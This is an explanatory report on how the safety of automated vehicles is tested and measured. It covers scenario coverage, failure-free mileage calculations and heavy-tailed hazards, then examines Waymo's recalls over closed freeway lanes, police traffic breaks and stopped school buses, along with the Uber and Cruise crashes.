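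Later work has tried to make such methods more adaptable and their results more certain. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments. DNV, a company that certifies the safety of ships and other machines, describes a method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that calculates an upper limit on the probability of failure at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. Some tests target conditions where failures seem likely, and the rest sample normal operation in case that guess is wrong. In simulations of a cruise control and a drone, this gave tighter limits than ordinary random testing.

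DNV says the guarantee holds only if the simulator and the assumed frequencies are realistic. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the developers assume, the crash estimate in the example above is half what it should be, however many simulations they run. A hazard missing from the simulator has no effect on the estimate. Simulating hostile traffic is also a poor way to find failures that no other road user causes. For that reason, *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* leaves out ISO 34502's scenarios about perception and vehicle control.

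### Measuring coverage

Menzel and colleagues noted in 2018 that an existing method for systematically deriving tests could not determine a meaningful level of coverage. Developers now have several measures of coverage, which are useful for different questions.

In *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (2022), Schallau and Naujokat arrange attributes in a tree and use software to sort stretches of simulated driving into the resulting classes. Coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number the tree allows. Their software also lists pairs of features that never occurred together, which is easier to act on than a long list of missing classes.

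Suppose a tree has three types of road, with or without rain and with or without a crossing pedestrian, which makes 12 classes. If the tests include nine of them, coverage is 75%. Full coverage would mean that every listed combination had occurred at least once, but the car might still fail on other examples of the same class, such as a child instead of an adult. The figure also depends on the tree. If the developer removes rain, only six classes remain, and coverage may rise to 100% with no new tests.

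**Coverage of parameter ranges.** Developers can divide the range of each quantity into steps and test every combination. For the cut-in, gaps from 3 to 120 m in steps of 1 m, speeds from 0 to 50 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, and speed ratios from 0.7 to 2 in steps of 0.1 give

118 × 51 × 14 = 84,252

tests. A simulator can run them all, and passing them would be strong evidence about this kind of cut-in if the car's behaviour changes smoothly between the tested points. Learned software may not behave so smoothly. The tests also hold everything else constant. They would reveal nothing about a car that cuts in, brakes at once and loses a ladder from its roof.

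Developers can test a catalogue by checking what share of real events fits its categories. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association compares its traffic scenarios with German, American and Japanese crash data. If every recorded crash fits, the catalogue has no large gap in the kinds of crash those records describe. It could still lack new kinds of vehicle, or mistakes that only automated cars make. Events also fit easily when the categories are broad. "Other object on the road" would cover a mattress, a cow and a live power line, although the car should respond to each differently.

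De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that every possible scenario in a domain fits at least one category, and acknowledge that covering them all might take very many categories. None of these measures can test that assumption, because each counts only what someone has already named or recorded. A catalogue can therefore be complete by these measures and still have no category for some possible scenarios.

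The 24 traffic scenarios in ISO 34502 include every combination of the roads and movements it lists. But *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) points out that the list assumes all vehicles behave reasonably, and so excludes U-turns and driving backwards. Czarnecki's catalogue has entries for illegal U-turns, reversing on a freeway and driving the wrong way. That exclusion was deliberate, but comparing catalogues that different people built from different sources can also expose accidental gaps, except those that all the catalogues share.

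The San Francisco power cut suggests one gap in scenario catalogues. A catalogue that describes hazards around a single vehicle has no category for many cars requesting help at the same time. Czarnecki's list includes malfunctioning traffic signals, but a test with one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well without revealing this problem.

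## How much driving would show that the unforeseen danger is small?

If automated cars drove about 275 million miles without killing anyone, that would be strong evidence that they kill no more often than American drivers do. Deaths from every cause would count, including those from dangers that nobody has listed. The evidence holds only if the cars and the roads stay much the same, and it does not show which dangers remain.

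### The failure-free mileage

Suppose that an automated car has the same small probability *r* of causing a death in every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>.

Let *r* be the highest rate that a tester would accept. The tester chooses a confidence level *C* and drives far enough that cars at this rate would have only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record:

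*e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence,

*n* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles.

The current rate gives a similar answer. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. But half-year rates can be lower than full-year rates. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, and the full-year rate was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At 1.10, the requirement is 272 million miles.

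Cars that are safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. Cars as deadly as human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles. Cars twice as safe would cause 1.5 on average, and would have only a 22% chance of passing by causing none. Even cars ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A tester can decide in advance to allow one death, but then needs 435 million miles for the same confidence.

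Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more demanding questions, and for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
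| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so much driving because an estimate that precise depends on observing about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. The third row allows a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the improvement.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before release. A commercial fleet of 5,000 taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover that distance in about a year. But those taxis would already be carrying passengers, so the public would bear the risk before developers had the evidence.

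One response is to expand in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that limits early risk and supports stronger predictions as safe miles accumulate. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

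### What the formula assumes

Koopman (2025), in an email titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to a system safety mailing list, called the RAND paper dated and listed reasons why such a calculation might not show that cars are acceptably safe. Ladkin (2025) replied the same day that nothing about the questions or the arithmetic was dated. They disagree less than it seems, because Ladkin argues that driving alone cannot show whether cars are acceptably safe in any reasonable time, and most of Koopman's objections concern what happens when someone tries to show it that way.

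The formula assumes that the software stays the same. Koopman objects that updates come perhaps as often as weekly, and that each one could invalidate earlier experience. The fleet of 5,000 taxis would drive about 5 million miles between weekly updates, less than a fiftieth of the distance required. Starting from zero each week is probably too strict, since many updates change little. Salako and Muhammad mention recent methods that carry evidence over to a new version by assuming that it is an improvement. That assumption can be wrong, as it was when retraining brought back the sample taxi's problem with low sun.

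The surroundings must also stay the same, but Koopman argues that they change continually. New kinds of vehicle appear, and cities redesign junctions. A company may also expand to places with different weather and customs, so a clean record in Phoenix is weaker evidence of safety in Boston than of safety in Phoenix.

A related assumption is that the failure rate is constant. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a car's reliability can change during testing. They still use a constant rate as a first approximation, partly because simple backup systems might keep the car's overall safety steady while its learned software changes. If the rate varies with driving conditions, the test miles must include those conditions in the same proportions as later use.

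Koopman's list omits the assumption that miles are independent, but Zhao and colleagues note that road and environmental conditions can make miles depend on each other. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles a year and has a fault that is deadly only in a severe flood. Each year there is a one-in-five chance of such a flood, in which the fault would cause 20 deaths. The long-run average is 1.45 deaths per 100 million miles, which is worse than human drivers. Yet the fleet has an 80% chance of no deaths in its first year, whereas under the formula that chance would be at most 5%. Adding taxis in the same city would not help, because the evidence depends on the number of floods.

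The benchmark for human drivers is uncertain too. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit organisation, reports 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, while NHTSA reports 1.02 for the same period. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark, for example by comparing their cars' record in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

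This matters particularly for a vehicle with a restricted operational design domain. Kalra and Paddock used the average for all US driving because they were considering vehicles that could drive anywhere a human can, and noted that other vehicles would need a different benchmark. If human drivers have half the average death rate on the roads and in the weather where the vehicle is allowed to operate, the requirement doubles to 550 million miles. A narrower domain can therefore make a car safer while making it harder to show that the car is safer than human drivers.

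Koopman's last objection, which no number of miles would answer, is that an average reveals little about where the risk falls. A fleet could cause fewer deaths overall while driving negligently in some situations or shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians.

### Using what engineers already know

The formula uses no evidence from before the road test. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior belief and updates it as the miles accumulate. Ladkin expected the two methods to give similar results. Zhao and colleagues show how much the Bayesian result depends on the prior belief.

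Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because they have verified its backup safety systems. For the other 10%, Zhao and colleagues assume that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, which is the case a clean record is least able to rule out. The odds are then 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The clean record has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles.

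If the engineers are only 10% sure, the odds in the car's favour have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Good evidence from elsewhere can cut the driving in RAND's calculation by three-quarters, but someone has to justify the 90%. Under these assumptions, no amount of driving could support a claim that the car is *more* than 100 times safer.

### Why finding and fixing faults takes so long

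Two papers from 1993 had already reached RAND's conclusion for software in general, and Ladkin was disappointed that RAND cited neither. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for one failure.

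Reaching the required reliability by fixing each bug as it appears can still take too long. Butler and Finelli examined a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why progress slows in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the system less. In one command and control system, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average.

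Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. If someone begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half. The same reasoning applies to miles, so after 275 million miles without a death, there is an even chance that the first death will come within the next 275 million.

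### A hundred kinds of surprise, or a hundred thousand

Test driving is also supposed to reveal dangers so that engineers can remove them. Koopman (2018), in the NASA workshop talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses an example to show how much this depends on the number of different dangers. A fleet meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. The example compares a case with 100 equally common kinds of surprise to one with 100,000.

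| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles per surprise of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average number of times each kind occurs | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen | almost all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind seen | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

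With 100 kinds, the developers see each one about ten times, and with luck they fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, the chance of seeing any particular one is

1 − *e*<sup>−0.01</sup> ≈ 0.00995,

so the developers see about 995 kinds. Even if they fix every one perfectly, 99,005 remain, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The new average distance between surprises is

100 billion / 99,005 ≈ 1.01 million miles.

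A billion miles of driving and nearly a thousand successful fixes have improved the car by 1%. The developers would need to drive about 69 billion miles to remove half the kinds of unforeseen danger this way.

The safety record before the fixes is the same in both cases, so the mileage formula cannot distinguish them. It can show that surprises are rare enough to accept, however many kinds there are. But if surprises are too frequent, the number of kinds determines whether more testing will help. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman warned that with a heavy tail, simply driving, failing and fixing might never make cars acceptably safe. Cars would also need to detect when they had met something new.

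Restricting the domain can do better because it removes kinds of surprise that nobody has seen. Suppose, for example, that half of the 100,000 kinds occur only in snow and the other half are equally likely in any weather. If the developers exclude snow and the car reliably stays out of it, the average distance between surprises in the remaining driving doubles to 2 million miles. They would otherwise have needed those 69 billion miles of testing to achieve the same improvement.

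But the remaining 50,000 kinds of surprise are each as rare as before, so another billion miles of testing and fixing would increase the distance between surprises only from 2 million miles to 2.02 million. Some restrictions would not even double the distance. If the company withdrew from half of a city and each half had its own surprises, the taxis would meet as many surprises per mile as before.

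### Is the tail really heavy?

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the slides for that talk, and the evidence is still mostly indirect.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, observed that people discussed the long tail without defining it clearly. They attributed the long-tail problem to dangerous events being rare in surroundings that can vary in very many ways. During training, software estimates how to adjust a neural network by averaging over many examples. If only one example in a million involves danger, the others add noise but almost no information about safety. Under Liu and Feng's assumptions, the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times larger than if the software ignored the harmless examples.

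This "curse of rarity" is a theoretical argument, and its long-tailed curve is an illustration rather than a measurement. The argument helps explain why networks learn so little from rare dangers, but it does not establish how many kinds of danger there are. The curse would apply even if there were only 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured a tail in recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. A neural network predicted each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation, which is a measure of how far the true value was likely to stray. The researchers then divided each prediction error by its predicted standard deviation. They found that the share *δ* of errors larger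 than *σ* predicted standard deviations roughly follows a *shifted power law*:

*δ* = (1 + *σ* / *a*)<sup>1/*k*</sup>,

where *a* is positive and *k* is negative. The fit was close, with an average *R*² of about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. When Chen and colleagues fixed *a* at 5, the average *k* was about −0.21 for human and automated driving alike. With those values, 3.7% of errors exceed five predicted standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, only about 0.00006% would. Across all the datasets, the bell curve understated the share of such errors by an average factor of about 70,000.

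That factor exaggerates the difference, because the network's predicted standard deviations were too small. With *a* = 5 and *k* = −0.21, the formula implies that the real standard deviation is about 2.2 times the predicted one. A bell curve widened to match would put 2.3% of errors beyond the same point, not far from 3.7%. But the two still differ enormously further out, where the formula puts about one error in 2,100 beyond 20 predicted standard deviations and the wider bell curve puts practically none.

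The difference also affected the crash rate when Chen and colleagues simulated human traffic. The simulated drivers had no crashes in 35 million miles with the bell curve, but 3.1 per million miles with the power law, close to the real rate of about 2.

This is good evidence that extreme manoeuvres are much more common than a bell curve suggests. But it concerns the size of sudden changes in acceleration, not the number of different causes, which is the subject of Koopman's example. Hard braking for a single familiar reason, such as a queue of stopped traffic, could alone produce a long tail of sizes.

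Conventional software provides a closer parallel. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. This is a heavy tail of *kinds*, though of software faults rather than traffic hazards. Czarnecki's catalogue of road hazards also suggests a heavy tail, since about 70% of its entries were found only during the search for recordings, but it has no frequencies. A heavy tail of unsafe surprises is therefore likely, but its weight for any particular fleet is unknown.

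### Estimating the share of surprises still unseen

A company can look for signs of a heavy tail in its own logs. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how much a sample has missed. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen is

*N*<sub>1</sub> / *N*,

where *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *N* is the total number of observations.

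Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds of event appear only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%, or one in 250. If the fleet logs an unusual event every 10,000 miles, it will encounter a new kind about every 2.5 million miles.

This works because each event in the log can be compared with the other 9,999. If none of them is of the same kind, the event would have been new to someone who had seen only those 9,999. This is true of 40 of the 10,000 events.

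The estimate distinguishes Koopman's two cases well. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear exactly once in a billion miles, so the estimated unseen share would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind seen, so the estimate would be 99%, and about 99% of later surprises would be new.

The method fails if later driving differs from the driving in the log. A log from one city's dry summer is no basis for predicting how many new kinds of event will appear in winter or in another city. Clustered events also distort the estimate. If 20 taxis report the same flooded street, the log contains 20 observations of something that happened once, and flooding no longer counts as a kind of event seen only once.

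The answer also depends on how engineers define a kind of event. With broader categories, fewer kinds will appear only once, so the estimate will fall even though the road is no safer. The log needs enough detail to separate events that matter in different ways. Salako and Muhammad examined a similar problem with a safety monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. A record of four errors in 50,000 decisions may not show whether the monitor intervened needlessly or failed to intervene when it should have. They found that such coarse records can lead even assessors who try to use them cautiously to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

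The log also omits any event the car didn't notice. And the estimate measures only how often new kinds of event will appear, not how much harm they will do. The unseen 0.4% could consist mostly of harmless litter, or it could include a collapsed bridge.

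## What does the record of driverless taxis show?

By Waymo's own calculation, its taxis are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers are. The taxis have also repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, driven past stopped school buses, and moved off after a police officer had stopped them. Both can be true because these situations are rare and most of the mistakes ended without a crash.

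### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles. Potter reports that the figures cover its *rider-only* miles, which the taxis drive with nobody at the wheel. If the taxis have *a* crashes in *m* million miles, and human drivers would have *h* crashes per million miles on the same roads, the reduction is

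1 − *a* / (*h* × *m*).

Waymo knows its mileage and has a good record of its crashes, so the main difficulty is estimating *h*. Waymo researchers estimated it in a study of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They took human drivers' crashes from police reports in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drove most. They also raised the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the researchers estimated for human drivers.

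Matching the streets makes the comparison much fairer than using a national average, but some differences remain. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a taxi that is safer than average may not be safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Human drivers also keep driving through some storms in which Waymo suspends its service. Both differences make the taxis look better than they would in a comparison with a careful driver in the same conditions.

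Errors in the human benchmark would have to be very large to reverse the result. An 82% reduction means that the taxis' injury crash rate is 0.18 times the benchmark, so their advantage would disappear only if the benchmark were 1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6 times the true human rate. If it were twice the true rate, the taxis would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. For serious crashes, the benchmark would have to be 20 times the true rate to erase the advantage.

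Waymo did this analysis itself. Outsiders can check part of it, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles and publishes the reports, but the mileage comes from the company. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo researchers on a comparison that used liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. That result is similar, though the study was not independent either.

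A percentage also doesn't show how many crashes it is based on. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes and the taxis had 5. The reduction is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 98%. If human drivers would have had 20 and the taxis had 1, the reduction is again 95%, but the interval runs from 72% to 99.9%. These intervals don't include uncertainty about the human benchmark.

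Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the evidence about them is weaker. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in the state since 2023. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 0.68 deaths over that distance, with a 51% chance of causing none. A record of no deaths over those miles would therefore be almost no evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

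Waymo has driven further across all its cities, and its fleet is now large enough to add miles quickly. If 4,488 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover the 275 million miles from the earlier formula in about 13 months. But the formula assumes that the software stays the same, and Waymo changed its software several times in the year to November 2026 to correct dangerous behaviour.

Anyone counting deaths also needs a rule for crashes the taxi did not cause. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another of the vehicles. Including such crashes avoids arguments about blame, but the human benchmark has to include them too.

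### How a low average can hide a dangerous situation

Suppose that unusual situations such as closed lanes make up one mile in 1,000, and that human drivers crash equally often in every kind of mile. A fleet has 95% fewer crashes than they do in ordinary driving but ten times as many in the unusual situations. Its overall crash rate, relative to human drivers, is

0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06.

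The fleet is still 94% safer on average. Its serious weakness changed that figure by one percentage point, which is well within the confidence intervals above.

Even this calculation assumes that the weakness causes crashes. A taxi that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds mileage but no crashes, so it slightly improves the company's record. To find such weaknesses, a company has to count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes, as ISO 21448 requires after release.

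### Closed freeway lanes

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered passengers freeway rides in November 2025. The cars must have passed many roadworks in that time, though often with a specialist on board who could take over. Five months after the passenger rides began, the taxis started driving into roadworks.

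*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed to notify NHTSA of a defect, describes taxis in Phoenix driving past ramp-closure signs and entering construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. This happened once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

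On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the taxi "started freaking out" near a merge of several lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The company said that in the May events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first problem requires better perception or a better map. Better cameras would not fix the second, because a car might detect every cone correctly and still drive between them if its software treated, say, a merging lorry as the greater danger.

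On 8 June Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to make remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

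Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, returned to freeways from 25 June, and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. Passenger rides on freeways resumed first in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the later counts from the recall documents Waymo filed in November.

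| Date in 2026 | Events | Where the taxis went |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | past a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | between cones in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | into closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | into closed freeway lanes |

According to Potter, three taxis entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. If these three are among the eight in the table, 18 of the 24 events happened on four days.

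This clustering is characteristic of a fleet because taxis with the same software are likely to misread the same row of cones in the same way, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately. The clustering also violates the mileage formula's assumption that miles are independent. A fleet can pass thousands of work zones without trouble, and then several of its cars can drive into one unusual layout within hours.

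Shared software also offers a remedy that human drivers lack. If the first car to enter a closed lane set off an alarm at once, the company could direct every other car away from that stretch of freeway. This would not protect workers from the first car, but it could keep the next six from entering.

The 24 events cannot be turned into a rate without the number of freeway miles the taxis drove or, better, the number of closures they passed. There is also no good human benchmark, because people who drive into a closed lane are rarely recorded unless they crash. The taxis may therefore drive into closed lanes less often than people do. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the one on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

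But the absence of a collision is weak reassurance in a work zone. Workers stand in a closed lane because they expect it to stay empty. Once a car has failed to obey the closure, their safety depends on its ability to avoid people and equipment at close range.

### The police traffic break

On 6 November, the day after the incident near Burlingame, a Waymo taxi on Interstate 280 came up behind a *traffic break*, in which police cars slow or hold all the traffic behind them so that crews can work on the road ahead. Hogan describes patrol cars that switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across every lane (*Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*).

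The California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from the freeway. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the taxi edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and that officers then closed the gap. According to Rivers, the taxi drove briefly onto the shoulder. It eventually rejoined the queue.

In a traffic break, police create a closure without signs, cones or an entry on a map, and the only evidence of it is the way they are driving. Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when first encountering one in California, but still concluded that a police car swerving with its lights on probably meant that no one should pass. The taxi's software apparently treated the patrol cars as slow traffic with a gap beside it, although the company's cars had been driving on California freeways for years.

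The June recall had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". Read literally, that condition covers the situation Waymo already knew about but not the similar one that followed, in which police were clearing debris from an open freeway.

### California's order and the November recalls

The DMV based its order of 11 November on both incidents. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the department, told KQED that the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed similar events on 18 May. The repetition evidently mattered as much as the danger. Entering work zones again after a recall was evidence that the company either had not yet understood the problem or had not fixed it, whereas a single entry could have been an oversight.

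The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, which it told Paoletto was to "evaluate our performance". Waymo carried passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, five of which had freeway service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire driverless fleet. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a software fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

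The other recall concerns junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a taxi obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. According to Rivers, the fault was that cars did not stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The taxi recognised the officer's gesture at first. The problem was keeping the instruction in force once the taxi could no longer see the officer. A rule to stay stopped until the officer waves the taxi on would work if a van blocked the view for five seconds, but it would leave the taxi waiting indefinitely if the officer had finished work and walked away behind the van. The software needs a way to tell these cases apart, but a camera image taken while the van is in the way may be identical in both.

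### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Atlanta and elsewhere when the law required them to wait because the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. School buses ought to be much easier to handle, because they are large, yellow and foreseeable, and they run on most school days.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Using these predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a taxi waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The taxi then moved off to clear the road while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

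Each part of this software had a sensible purpose. The cars already had the features for making way, which had not caused this behaviour until Waymo changed the prediction method. A test of the new predictions might therefore have shown an improvement, and a school bus test from before the change would have been out of date. Similarly, retraining the sample taxi to detect scooters brought back its problem with low sun.

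Waymo found the fault fairly quickly. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October its engineers traced a rise in such cases to its cause. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its usual release schedule, and recalled 3,067 cars in December. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

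Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. The comparison helps estimate the overall risk, since many people break this law, but it is less relevant to whether the behaviour is acceptable. Children cross in front of a stopped bus because they expect traffic to wait, and a company that knows its cars may not wait has a reason to fix them even if human drivers do worse.

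The correction did not end the violations. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. NHTSA will also investigate what caused the incidents. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and some of the later incidents may be unrelated to the original fault.

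The record may have improved since then. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing. However, citations are an incomplete measure because a police officer or a camera on the bus has to record the violation, and the first known case did not lead to a citation.

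Austin's school district gave Waymo a chance to collect training data on school buses, but Wired reported in March 2026 that this had not solved the problem. Waymo's account of the original fault suggests one reason. In that account, the taxis had already slowed or stopped for the bus, so they had recognised it, and their mistake was deciding to move again. More data could correct that decision only if Waymo used it to train or test the part of the software that made it, not just to improve recognition.

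With both school buses and hand signals, the taxi stopped when it should have but started moving again too soon. A developer who ended each test as soon as the car stopped would have passed it in both cases. The scenario catalogue could include a school bus and an officer directing traffic, and the coverage figures would look complete, even though each test ended a few seconds before the dangerous part of the scenario.

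Driverless taxis can also be dangerous near schools when no bus is involved. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, opened inquiries.

### Two earlier crashes

The best-known failures of earlier companies also happened on ordinary streets inside the intended domain. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone.

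The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when it was some 110 m away and travelling at about 44 mph. By the earlier stopping formula, it needed only about 58 m to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of 5 m/s². But Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her previous movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid braking for false alarms.

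Pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this was an edge case only in the sense that the system's design covered it badly. A longer list of rare events would not have helped. Uber needed to ask what the software would do with an object that fitted none of its categories, or that seemed to fit several in succession.

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service was much stranger. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misidentified the crash as a side impact and began to pull the car over, as Cruise had designed it to do after such a collision. The car dragged the pedestrian, who was underneath, about 20 feet.

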